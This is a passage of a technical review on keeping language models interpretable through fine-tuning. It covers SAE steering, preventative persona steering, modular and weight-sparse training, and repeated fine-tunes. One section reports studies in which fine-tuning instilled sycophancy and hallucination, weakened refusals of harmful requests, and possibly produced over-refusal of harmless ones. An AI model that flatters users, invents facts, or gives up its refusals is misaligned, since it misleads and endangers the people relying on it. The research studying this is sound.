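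In the table, MMLU tests general knowledge, TruthfulQA tests resistance to common falsehoods, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. The last column is the length-adjusted share of open-ended answers that a judge preferred to a reference model's. "No style" means the researchers barred the adapter from changing latents related to style and formatting.

| Model | Preference loss | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Win rate |
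|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, original | 6.99 | 30.11 | 55.77 | 53.45 | 8.48 |
| 2B, full fine-tuning | 2.19 | 50.28 | 61.35 | 4.40 | not given |
| 2B, FSRL | 2.58 | 41.95 | 56.10 | 7.05 | 0.98 |
| 2B, FSRL, no style | 3.90 | 42.34 | 60.13 | 1.97 | 2.93 |
| 9B, original | 6.09 | 33.86 | 61.02 | 75.73 | 34.71 |
| 9B, full fine-tuning | 2.74 | 58.24 | 59.4 | 77.78 | not given |
| 9B, FSRL | 2.46 | 43.69 | 62.08 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
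| 9B, FSRL, no style | 2.62 | 40.49 | 62.80 | 18.57 | 5.57 |

On the 9B model, FSRL reached a lower preference loss than full fine-tuning (2.46 versus 2.74). However, the fully fine-tuned model was a public checkpoint from SimPO's developers, so the two differed in training recipe as well as method. On the 2B model, Ferrao and colleagues trained both versions themselves, and full fine-tuning had the lower loss.

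FSRL's score on GSM8K fell from 75.73 to 0.00, and its win rate fell from 34.71% to 0.20%. In sample answers from the 2B model, words run together without spaces and characters from other scripts appear. The preference loss doesn't measure this because it only compares the probabilities of two texts that the model didn't write. Training can lower the loss by making the worse response very improbable, even if the model's own writing deteriorates. Ferrao and colleagues point out that SimPO has no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model.

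Steering latents may not inherently cause the collapse in mathematics. An earlier version of the 2B adapter reached almost the same preference loss (2.60) but scored 44.05 on GSM8K, compared with 7.05 for the final version. The earlier version used a different SAE, had no ReLU to keep latents from going negative, and changed 360 latents per token instead of 95. The damage was therefore much greater in the version that changed fewer latents. Ferrao and colleagues prefer the final version because it is sparser, but they didn't vary the SAE and the ReLU separately to find out which one lowered the mathematics score.

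The baseline MMLU scores look wrong. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. The original 9B model scored only 33.86%, yet it solved three quarters of the GSM8K problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size, scored between 58.0% and 62.9% in another group's tests, even after fine-tuning on undesirable data. Preference training seems to have raised the 9B model's score by 24 points, though such training mostly teaches a model how to phrase answers and adds few new facts. The most likely explanation is that the original models handled the test's format badly. Ferrao and colleagues used a standard testing program but don't report the prompt format or the number of worked examples. Until somebody repeats the test in a format suited to these models, FSRL's apparent gain of about 10 points on the 9B model isn't evidence of greater knowledge.

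### How much of the work style features did

Because FSRL acts through labelled latents, researchers can switch off part of what it learned and measure the effect. Ferrao and colleagues had a language model use the labels to sort the latents into style (punctuation, lists, layout) and alignment (honesty, ethics, safety). Zeroing the adapter's changes to the alignment latents raised the 2B model's preference loss only from 2.58 to 2.63, while zeroing its changes to the style latents raised it to 5.12. They conclude that the adapter reduced the loss mostly by changing presentation.

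This seems right for the 2B model. Training lowered the loss by 4.41, and removing the style changes undid 2.54 of that, or 58%. On the 9B model, removing them raised the loss from 2.46 to 3.21, which undid 21% of the 3.63 improvement. Removing both groups raised the loss to 4.10, so more than half of the improvement remained and must have come from latents in neither group. Sorting errors may explain part of this, because in a sample of 300 latents from the 9B model's SAE, the sorting found only 23 of the 67 that a human called stylistic. But when Ferrao and colleagues retrained the 9B adapter without access to the style latents, its loss rose only to 2.62, so it could fit the preference data nearly as well without them.

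Researchers can also learn less from the labels than they might hope. For three sample prompts about Broadway actors, US state names and music of the 1920s, the same five latents changed most in the 2B model, with labels such as legal proceedings and mathematical notation. A reader could see from this that the adapter was doing much the same thing regardless of the question, but couldn't have predicted from the labels alone that words would run together.

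That repetition raises the question of whether a fixed vector could have done as well. Ferrao and colleagues tried vectors computed from the average difference between better and worse responses, and the best reached a loss of 5.39, which is worse than the 5.0 of a model that favours neither response. They conclude that a fixed vector can't represent such varied preferences. But they never trained a fixed vector on the preference loss, and trained fixed vectors did well on mathematics. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from training the change and how much from varying it by token.

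### AxBench and the reply to it

FSRL changes dozens of latents at once, but the simplest way to steer with an SAE uses a single latent. The evidence on single-latent steering depends heavily on which latent the researcher picks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a model follows ordinary instructions while bringing in a given concept, such as baseball. GPT-4o rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. Simple baselines beat SAE steering, and prompting the model to mention the concept worked best.

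In a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested SAE steering of Gemma-2-9B-it on posts from several Stack Exchange forums. It came close to the score that AxBench had reported for LoRA but remained behind prompting. These results support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title, that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

Jørgensen and Hansen kept AxBench's scoring formula but changed how latents were chosen and how the steering strength was set. AxBench used labels that a language model had written for the latents. Jørgensen and Hansen started from the tags that users give their posts, and looked for latents that fire on a large share of the tokens in posts with a given tag and seldom in other posts. They discarded tags with few posts, kept only latents whose directions seemed likely to affect the output, and tested the 50 best matches for each forum.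 They also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all of them.

Feature selection appears to matter apart from the labels. With the old labels, latents picked by the new procedure still steered better than random ones, which did about as poorly as AxBench had reported. The sparsity of the SAE made little difference.

The claim of near parity with LoRA is weaker. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, where the concepts were different and probably harder. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, which they suggest is because the model understood the simpler labels better. LoRA would probably have scored higher on the new concepts too, but they didn't rerun it.

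For interpretability, Jørgensen and Hansen's results on the concept rating are more useful than the comparison with LoRA. On that rating alone, the gap between SAE steering and prompting mostly closed. So for these selected latents, labels based on where a latent fires also described its effect on the output. The "AI self-disclaimer" latent showed that this can't be assumed. Jørgensen and Hansen regard feature steering as a controlled way of damaging a model, more useful for research than in products.

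### Predicting the side effects of steering one feature

Some of that damage falls on other features. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked whether researchers can tell in advance which latents will disturb the fewest others. If uⱼ is the strength of latent j at a later layer, then adding αd to an earlier activation h changes it by approximately

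Δuⱼ ≈ α ∇uⱼ(h) · d

where the gradient ∇uⱼ(h) is the direction in which uⱼ rises fastest. A direction d that overlaps with many of these gradients will disturb many later latents.

Duan steered 300 latents in each of four models, adding one unit of each latent's decoder direction at the last token of many short texts. Duan measured collateral change as the number of later latents that moved by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the model's output, and stability as how similarly steering changed the output from text to text. Duan then tried to predict these results from statistics available without steering, such as how close a latent's direction lies to others in the dictionary and how strongly it pushes particular words in the output.

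The rank correlation between the predicted and actual number of disturbed latents was 0.56 in GPT-2 Small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean the predictions ranked all the latents correctly.) Predictions based only on how often or how strongly a latent fires did worse.

The practical gain was smaller. Duan used the predictions to pick latents expected to be clean or messy, then steered them on new texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the clean group caused about 26% less collateral change for the same effect but was no more stable. In GPT-2 Small, the clean group was better on both measures. In Pythia-70M it was better only on stability, and in Gemma-2-2B it caused just 4% less collateral change. The best predictor of collateral change was crowding among dictionary directions in GPT-2 Small, but the direct push on output words in Llama.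 Researchers would therefore have to refit the predictor for each model and SAE, which requires steering a sample of latents first.

A strength of one unit is also small for changing behaviour. Jørgensen and Hansen searched strengths from 100 to 575 in Gemma-2-9B-it. The approximation above holds only for small changes, and in GPT-2 Small the advantage in collateral change had already weakened at a strength of 2. Duan's method may identify safe latents for gentle steering but fail to do so at the strengths that AxBench requires.

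### Preventative steering during fine-tuning

In their 2025 work on persona vectors, Chen, Arditi and colleagues use steering to shape what a model learns during fine-tuning. A persona vector is an activation direction for a trait such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or hallucination (making things up). If the training data display an unwanted trait, the developer uses preventative steering, adding the trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards.

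Steering a model towards an unwanted trait during training can reduce how much of that trait the weights learn. Suppose the training data reward a shift of 3 units along the trait direction. Without steering, the weights learn to produce all 3. If the steering vector supplies 2, the weights need to learn only the remaining 1, so only 1 is left when the developer removes the vector. In practice, the weights can learn the trait in other ways, so the subtraction won't be this exact.

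Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, recommended the method partly because it preserves MMLU scores. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested how it affects refusals. They fine-tuned three models on data full of sycophancy or hallucination, varying the vector's strength c from 0 to 3. They measured attack success, the percentage of HarmBench's harmful requests that the model carried out.

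| Model and training data | Trait score, c = 3 | Attack success, c = 0 | Attack success, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

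Fine-tuning without the vector raised the trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. At full strength, preventative steering removed most of the sycophancy in Llama, but much less of either trait in the other cases. MMLU scores never varied by more than 2.1 points as the strength changed, which supports Chen and Arditi's finding.

The effect on refusals was much larger than the effect on hallucination. Most of the change in refusals came at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96% in every model. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on hallucinated answers had weakened the models' refusals and that the vector largely prevented this. But they didn't report attack success for the original models or test whether the steered models refused harmless requests, so the low attack success rates could partly reflect excessive caution. For sycophancy, the direction of change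 differed across the three safety tests. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with another set of unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% while attack success on HarmBench stayed the same. Each result comes from one training run.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compared preventative steering with other methods in nine experiments where the data taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as answering in French and giving dangerous advice. Preventative steering was among the best existing methods, and on average it did better than removing the unwanted concept's directions from the activations during training, an approach similar to Nadaf's persona experiment. Their own method replaces the steering vector with a frozen LoRA that is trained to produce the unwanted trait and is also discarded after training. One version kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative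 steering and suppressed the unwanted one more, though the uncertainty in these averages was large.

Preventative steering changes the weights, so it lacks the main advantage of ordinary steering. In *Shifting the Gradient*, for instance, rank-64 LoRA adapters are trained on all the linear matrices while the vector is active. Removing the vector afterwards doesn't restore the original model, and the anchor's SAE is at the same risk of no longer fitting as after any other LoRA fine-tune. The risk could be greater, since training adapts the later layers to activations that contain the vector, and the finished model then runs without it. To test whether preventing a trait also prevents drift in other features, one could run the anchor's SAE on two models fine-tuned on the same data, one with the vector and one without. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Riché and colleagues report such a test.

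## Training modules with connection costs and keeping them separate

The constraints described so far act on densely trained networks, where a change to one part can affect almost any other. Another approach is to train the network so that its parts are largely separate from the start. If a skill sits in a module with few connections to the rest, later fine-tuning might change only that module, and researchers' existing descriptions of the others would still be accurate. The idea comes from biology, where researchers have long asked why brains and other natural networks have modules.

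### Networks evolved with a connection cost

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested one explanation for modules, that they arise because connections carry a cost. They simulated the evolution of small networks, with fitter networks leaving more copies, subject to random mutations. Each network received the eight pixels of an artificial retina and had to indicate whether both the left half and the right half contained an "object", meaning one of a list of patterns. In one set of runs, selection depended only on performance. In the other, selection also favoured a low connection cost, the summed squared length of all connections, though the cost affected selection only 25% of the time.

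They measured modularity with a score called Q, which compares a network with random ones. In its common form for undirected networks,

Q = Σ [l/L − (d/2L)²]

The sum runs over modules. L is the number of connections in the network, l is the number inside the module, and d is the number of connection ends attached to the module's units. If a network has ten connections, with four inside each of two modules and two between them, each module has ten of the 20 ends and contributes 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, so Q is 0.3. With five connections inside each module and none between, Q would be 0.5, the maximum for two modules. An algorithm searches for the division into modules that gives the highest Q.

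After 25,000 generations, the median Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The left and right pixels fell into different modules in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it. In 39% of the runs with the cost, one unit output the exact answer for the left half and another output the exact answer for the right, so a researcher could have labelled both units. The networks with the cost also performed slightly better, and Clune and colleagues suggest this is because those networks had fewer connections to optimize.

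Clune and colleagues then changed the question to whether either half contained an object, which uses the same two sub-answers in a new combination. Networks evolved with the cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for those evolved without it. When the researchers reversed the order of the tasks, the medians were 12 and 222.5. This kind of new task is the most favourable for a modular network, because only the last step has to change. The number of generations doesn't show whether the two modules stayed intact.

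Modules in a network with a high Q don't necessarily match the parts of its task. The connection cost also raised modularity on a problem that needed information from all eight pixels at once, though by less than on the retina task. So a researcher who finds modules still has to work out what each one does.

In a 2015 follow-up, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved networks that also learned during their simulated lifetimes. Networks evolved with a connection cost learned new skills faster and kept more of their old ones. This is evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't establish whether an analysis of the old modules would still have applied after the networks learned new skills.

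### Brain-inspired modular training

Large networks learn by gradient descent rather than evolution, and ordinary training gives their neurons no positions, so there are no distances between them. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes neither the network's output nor the usual penalties on weights. Researchers had already tried to encourage modules in networks trained this way. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reports that trained networks are often more modular than randomly initialized ones, and that a penalty can make simple networks more modular with little loss of accuracy.

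Brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), which Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced, gives each neuron a fixed position, for example on a plane with one row per layer. The training loss becomes

L = L_task + λ Σ d|w|

where w is a connection's weight and d is its length. Biases also carry a small cost. Suppose a network has two weights of 0.5, one on a connection of length 1 and the other on a connection of length 4. They cost 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 before multiplication by λ. An ordinary penalty on absolute weights (called L1) would charge 0.5 for each. In plain gradient descent, the connection cost also pushes the longer connection towards zero four times as hard, so the network keeps a long connection only if it reduces the task loss enough.

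Gradient descent can get stuck with long connections that only a large rearrangement would shorten. Every few hundred steps, BIMT therefore tries swapping the most strongly connected neurons in each layer with others in that layer. If a swap shortened the example's longer connection to length 1, the cost would fall from 2.5 to 1. A swap moves all of a neuron's connections and may lengthen some of them, so BIMT makes it only if the total cost falls. Swapping doesn't change the function the network computes.

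Liu and colleagues tested BIMT on small problems that took at most two hours on a laptop. In one, a network had to compute two formulas, one from inputs x₂ and x₄ and the other from x₁ and x₃. BIMT split the network into two parallel modules, each connected only to the inputs its formula needed. On a comparable problem, L1 alone gave a sparse network without clear modules. When a network learned to combine permutations of four objects, only nine neurons in its input representation stayed active, and one of them showed whether a permutation was even or odd. The penalty had aligned that feature with a single neuron, so a researcher could read it without an SAE.

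Modules that look separate can still depend on one another. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 developed three parallel modules, and removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The modules seem to supply different parts of the answer. Liu and colleagues compare them to majority voting, but three reliable voters would usually still reach the right answer after losing one. Fine-tuning that changed one module could therefore make the network's answers wrong, even if the weights of the other two stayed the same.

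The effect on performance ranged from none to a large relative increase in error. Accuracy stayed at 100% on the three simplest classification tasks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, which means a third more mistakes. On one formula, the loss rose about elevenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013. Liu and colleagues give the size of only one transformer in these tests. It had two layers of width 32 with one attention head each, so the results are weak evidence about language models.

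Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the modules help researchers find circuits. He trained digit classifiers in five ways, then compared digits such as 8 and 3, using activation patching, to look for neurons that detect circles. He also looked for neurons that detect straight lines. The table gives the distance between the circuit's output and the whole network's (lower is better), with 95% intervals. The last column gives the sparsity of the circle circuit, from 0 to 1.

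| Training | Circles | Straight lines | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 0.864 |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 0.955 |
| L1 with swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 0.963 |
| L1 with lengths | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 0.982 |
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 0.986 |

Most of the improvement came from sparsity, which L1 provides without any positions or lengths. BIMT did clearly better than L1 on circles, but on straight lines the difference was well within the error. The intervals come from resampling the test images, and Nainani apparently trained each kind of network only once, so another training run might change the order of the last four rows. BIMT sped up the search by less than 3%. The swaps raised memory use during training by almost half and lengthened training considerably.

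Nainani also warns that a penalty that removes connections might pack several features into each remaining neuron. The network's diagram would then be tidy, but its neurons would be polysemantic.

Both studies used networks small enough to inspect by eye. Larger networks would require methods for extracting the modules and working out what they do. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) adds such methods and extends the distance penalty to reinforcement learning.

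### Penalties without positions

In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (2025), Golechha and colleagues use a loss that favors non-interacting clusters. Like other newer penalties, it doesn't need a map of neurons. They report smaller and more separate circuits in image classifiers and small language models.

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) started from the fact that biological neurons are noisier when more active. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to compute four unrelated functions, each of one input. During training, they added random noise to every neuron, with variance proportional to |h|^α, where h is the neuron's activation. With α at 0, the noise variance was the same for all neurons and no modules formed. With α at 1 or 2, the network separated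 into four channels, one for each function.

The reason appears when one calculates how much the noise adds to the squared error. For a network with one hidden layer, the average addition is

σ² Σ w²|h|^α

where σ sets the strength of the noise and the sum runs over all connections from the hidden neurons to the outputs. If α is 0, the activations drop out and what remains is weight decay, the standard penalty on squared weights. Rotating the hidden activations leaves that penalty unchanged, so a network that mixes all its inputs pays no more than one that keeps them apart. If α is above 0, the penalty depends on individual neurons' activations and a rotation does change it. In a network that mixes its inputs, noise caused by one input also reaches outputs that have nothing to do with it.

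Qian and colleagues turned this into a penalty that needs no noise, Σ w²h², summed over all layers, where h is a neuron's activation and w is one of its outgoing weights. A neuron with activation 2 and two outgoing weights of 0.5 adds (0.25 + 0.25) × 4 = 2 to the penalty. A neuron whose outgoing weights are near zero adds almost nothing however active it is, so this penalty seldom silences neurons permanently, whereas a penalty on activations alone did.

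With this penalty, we can see from a network's wiring at which step it combines information. When the task required mixing two of the four inputs before applying the functions, the first layer had three modules and the later layers had four. When the task required mixing two of the results at the end, every layer except the last had four separate modules.

The training data also have to show that the task has separate parts, which severely limits the method. To learn that an output doesn't depend on some input, the network needs examples close enough together to show that changing the input has no effect. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples needed grows roughly as D × m^D, where D is the number of inputs and m is the number of points needed for one input. If m were 10, four inputs would take about 40,000 examples and eight would take 800 million. Their experiments confirmed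 exponential growth. When the noise itself was used in training, stronger noise gave clearer modules but a higher test loss.

### Gradient routing

A connection cost encourages modules to form but doesn't specify what goes into them. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets the developer decide, by assigning each kind of training data to a region of the network and using masks to block its gradients elsewhere. The masks can differ from token to token.

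The method takes one extra line of code per layer. It multiplies the layer's output by the mask, then adds a copy of the output that blocks gradients, multiplied by one minus the mask. If a neuron's output is 3, the two terms are 3 and 0 when its mask is 1, and 0 and 3 when its mask is 0. The next layer receives 3 in both cases, so the prediction doesn't change. But the example's gradient can pass back through that neuron and train the weights that feed it only when the mask is 1.

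Cloud and colleagues first applied this to an autoencoder that compresses an image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then reconstructs it. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the top 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the bottom 16, with an L1 penalty on the code. They then trained a new decoder on the bottom half alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but for the other digits it produced nearly the same image every time. As with a retrained probe, this failure is good evidence that the information was absent from the bottom half. Results varied negligibly across 20 runs. Ordinary training would not have produced this separation, since an autoencoder trained only on one group of digits reconstructed the other group quite well.

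Gradient routing can also collect related material that the developer never labelled, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They trained a 303-million-parameter language model. Wherever the next word was "California", they let gradients reach only one coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the words most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. Adding a number to the coordinate made the model write about California. They had therefore chosen the feature's location before training, instead of having to find it afterwards with an SAE.

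They attribute absorption to features that the routed region learns from the labelled data and that also help predict related text. Because the region takes part in every prediction, it reduces the error on that text, which puts less pressure on other parts of the network to learn the same features. Absorption didn't occur in a rival method that gave labelled stories a separate expert and kept that expert out of all other predictions.

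Cloud and colleagues wanted to use this to remove a skill by deleting its region. In a model with 28 million parameters, they routed stories about forests and trees to extra neurons and then removed those neurons. When they had labelled only some of the forest stories, this removed more of the skill than retraining the model without the labelled ones. It also raised the loss on all other stories, and the increase was larger when they routed more data.

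In their largest model, which had 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on virology texts by 1.69, but it raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, so the region was far from a separate virology module. After 32 steps of training on ordinary text and up to 20 on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology and 0.03 higher on ordinary text. The model therefore recovered more fully on ordinary text than on virology. Cloud and colleagues also warn that results depend strongly on which data one routes, where, and with what mask.

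### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) took the more radical step of removing most of the connections in a language model. They trained transformers on Python code with nearly all weights at zero. After each optimizer step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The fraction kept fell gradually from all of the weights to a target, about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

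They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, freezing every other unit at its average activation. When sparse and dense models had the same loss on ordinary code, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. Deleting only the units in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on them.

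The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects that a string has opened. Another is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

Another circuit decides whether to close a nested list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model fail. It did, as did dense models of similar ability. Predicting an unknown error from a circuit diagram is much better evidence of understanding than using the diagram to explain familiar behaviour.

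However, small circuits are not necessarily modules. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 link these components to parts of the model that the task doesn't need. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task could therefore change what these components receive or how later layers use their outputs. The circuits also contain some polysemantic neurons, especially for harder tasks.

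These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed width, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but worsens predictions. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect these models never to match the most capable dense ones.

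Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one alongside it. At each layer, a small trained module called a bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training also encourages the output to match the dense model's predictions when a run switches from one model to the other partway through. In a pair of four-layer models, they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect in the expected direction.

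Gao and colleagues note that one can view each bridge as an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so fine-tuning the dense model can make the bridge outdated, as it can any frozen dictionary.

### Labels for single weights

If a model has few enough weights, researchers may be able to label them one at a time. This is mostly hopeless in an ordinary model because each weight affects many features. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write short Python functions describing those places. One weight in a model trained on stories mattered mainly around words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

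To test a description, they restored the weight only at positions where the description applied, and then only at the other positions. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it where the description applies cuts the increase to 0.002, those positions account for 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else cuts the increase only to 0.009, the other positions account for 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. A description that applies to more than half of all positions fails automatically.

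The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. "Robust" means that the average score over ten further samples of text was reliably high enough.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

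The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which have the same architecture and training data. The sparse model's robust rate is about six times the dense one's. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on predictions passed the robust test, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each model have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled only feed-forward layers, and their descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

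With labelled weights, a developer could check a later fine-tune without running an SAE, by listing the labelled weights it changed. But a weight can keep its value while the neurons it connects change meaning, so the developer would still need to repeat the test on the new model.

### When the penalty or mask comes off

Whether modules last after the training that produced them ends matters most for a series of fine-tunes, but none of these experiments tests this directly. Clune and colleagues kept the connection cost in place when they changed the task. In several of their runs, Liu and colleagues cut the penalty to a tenth for the last 5,000 of 20,000 steps. The networks were still modular at the end, but the task was the same and the penalty never reached zero. Cloud and colleagues trained further without masks only after deleting the routed region.

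Qian and colleagues trained networks that were modular from the start, with no added constraint except weight decay, and these generalized much better to new combinations of inputs than fully connected networks did. However, they had built the separation in by hand by leaving out the connections between modules, so training couldn't create them.

Fine-tuning might erode the modules, because performance alone doesn't favor modular networks. When Clune and colleagues mapped the best networks at each level of modularity and connection cost, they found perfect performance throughout the map, including among non-modular networks with high connection costs. But fine-tuning starts from the modular network and usually changes its weights only slightly. If the new task splits into the same parts as the old one, connections between modules bring little benefit, and their gradients should largely cancel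 out. A task that needs both modules at once would be a harder test of whether they stay separate.

Weight-sparse models are probably the most easily disrupted by further training. Gao and colleagues' training computes gradients for every weight, including those at zero, and only pruning after each step keeps those weights at zero. Without pruning, AdamW would immediately move nearly all of them. Suppose a neuron has one connection of 0.5 and 999 connections at zero, and 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005 move each of the 999 by 0.005. If all the inputs have size 1 and random signs, the new connections together typically change the original signal of 0.5 by √999 × 0.005, or about 0.16. Merging an ordinary LoRA adapter would also make the zero weights nonzero.

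Developers can prevent this by masking the update so that weights at zero stay at zero. This would preserve the wiring diagram exactly, though connection strengths could still change, and the model could learn only what its existing connections allow. With BIMT, developers can keep the penalty during fine-tuning, but the penalty rewards any arrangement with short connections, not specifically the one researchers have labelled. Developers would also have to switch off the neuron swaps or record them, because a swap changes a labelled neuron's number.

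A test of whether modules last needs a fixed reference, as tests of feature drift do, because Q is normally the score of the best division an algorithm can find. If fine-tuning replaced two modules with two new ones, each containing half of the neurons from each old module, Q could stay at 0.42 even though every boundary the researchers had recorded was wrong. Q for the original division would be close to zero. Researchers would therefore have to keep the anchor's division, fine-tune with the penalty off on one new task that fits the old boundaries and another that cuts across them, and compute Q for the old division after each. Removing each old module before and after fine-tuning would then show whether it still did the same job.

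## Applying constraints over a series of fine-tunes

Most constraints limit the changes made in a single training run. A developer who fine-tunes a model five times applies the limit five times, and usually nothing limits the total change.

The simplest example is rank, which can grow over a series of fine-tunes even when each update is limited. One rank-16 adapter can change a matrix's output along at most 16 directions, but the next adapter can add 16 more, so five merged updates can have a combined rank of 80. For a 2,304 × 2,304 matrix, 144 such updates could together reach full rank, as full fine-tuning can.

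Feature overlap can shrink in a similar way. SAE-FT kept 78% of the anchor's active latents active after one fine-tune. Suppose each fine-tune had an overlap of 0.78 with the previous version, and the losses were independent. After five fine-tunes, the overlap with the original would be 0.78⁵, or 0.29, which is fewer than 5 of 16 latents. Real losses may not be independent. The overlap would stay at 0.78 if each later fine-tune dropped only latents that earlier ones had added, and it would reach zero if each dropped only original latents. Step-by-step scores therefore can't replace a direct comparison with the original model.

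### Choosing the anchor model

When fine-tuning a model repeatedly, the developer has to choose an anchor, the version from which penalties and drift are measured. Suppose five tasks each require moving an activation one more unit in the same new direction, and the penalty is the squared distance from the anchor. Each move adds a penalty of 1 if the anchor is always the latest version, but if it is the original model, the fifth move raises the penalty by 5² − 4² = 9.

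Anchoring each fine-tune to the original model keeps total drift small and old labels valid, but it increasingly hinders new concepts, including those the developer taught the model in earlier rounds. Anchoring to the latest version makes it easier for the model to keep learning, but the reference then includes every earlier loss, so small losses add up.

Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2025), in *Sculpting Subspaces*, use the latest version. Before each task, they compute the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the current weights. They then train all the weights but remove part of each gradient:

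∇W ← ∇W − UUᵀ∇W VVᵀ

Here U and V hold the matrix's strongest output and input directions. Directions that an earlier task strengthened enough become protected, while those it weakened can lose protection. The rule blocks only changes that connect strong inputs to strong outputs, which is a quarter of the possible changes if U and V each cover half of the directions. The response to old inputs can still change along weaker output directions. Nayak and colleagues report up to 7% higher average accuracy than earlier methods, but accuracy doesn't measure which features changed.

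*SafeAnchor* (2026) uses Fisher scores to find adapter directions that matter for safe behaviour, protects them, and expands the protected set after each new domain.

Refitting the dictionary after every fine-tune keeps it accurate for the current model, but researchers then have to match the new latents to the old ones. If they matched 95% correctly in each round and the errors were independent, about 77% of the labels would be right after five rounds. A reasonable compromise would be to freeze the original dictionary and train extra latents on whatever it fails to reconstruct. The old latents would keep their indices, but researchers would still have to test whether their labels fit.

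### Keeping new adapters perpendicular to old ones

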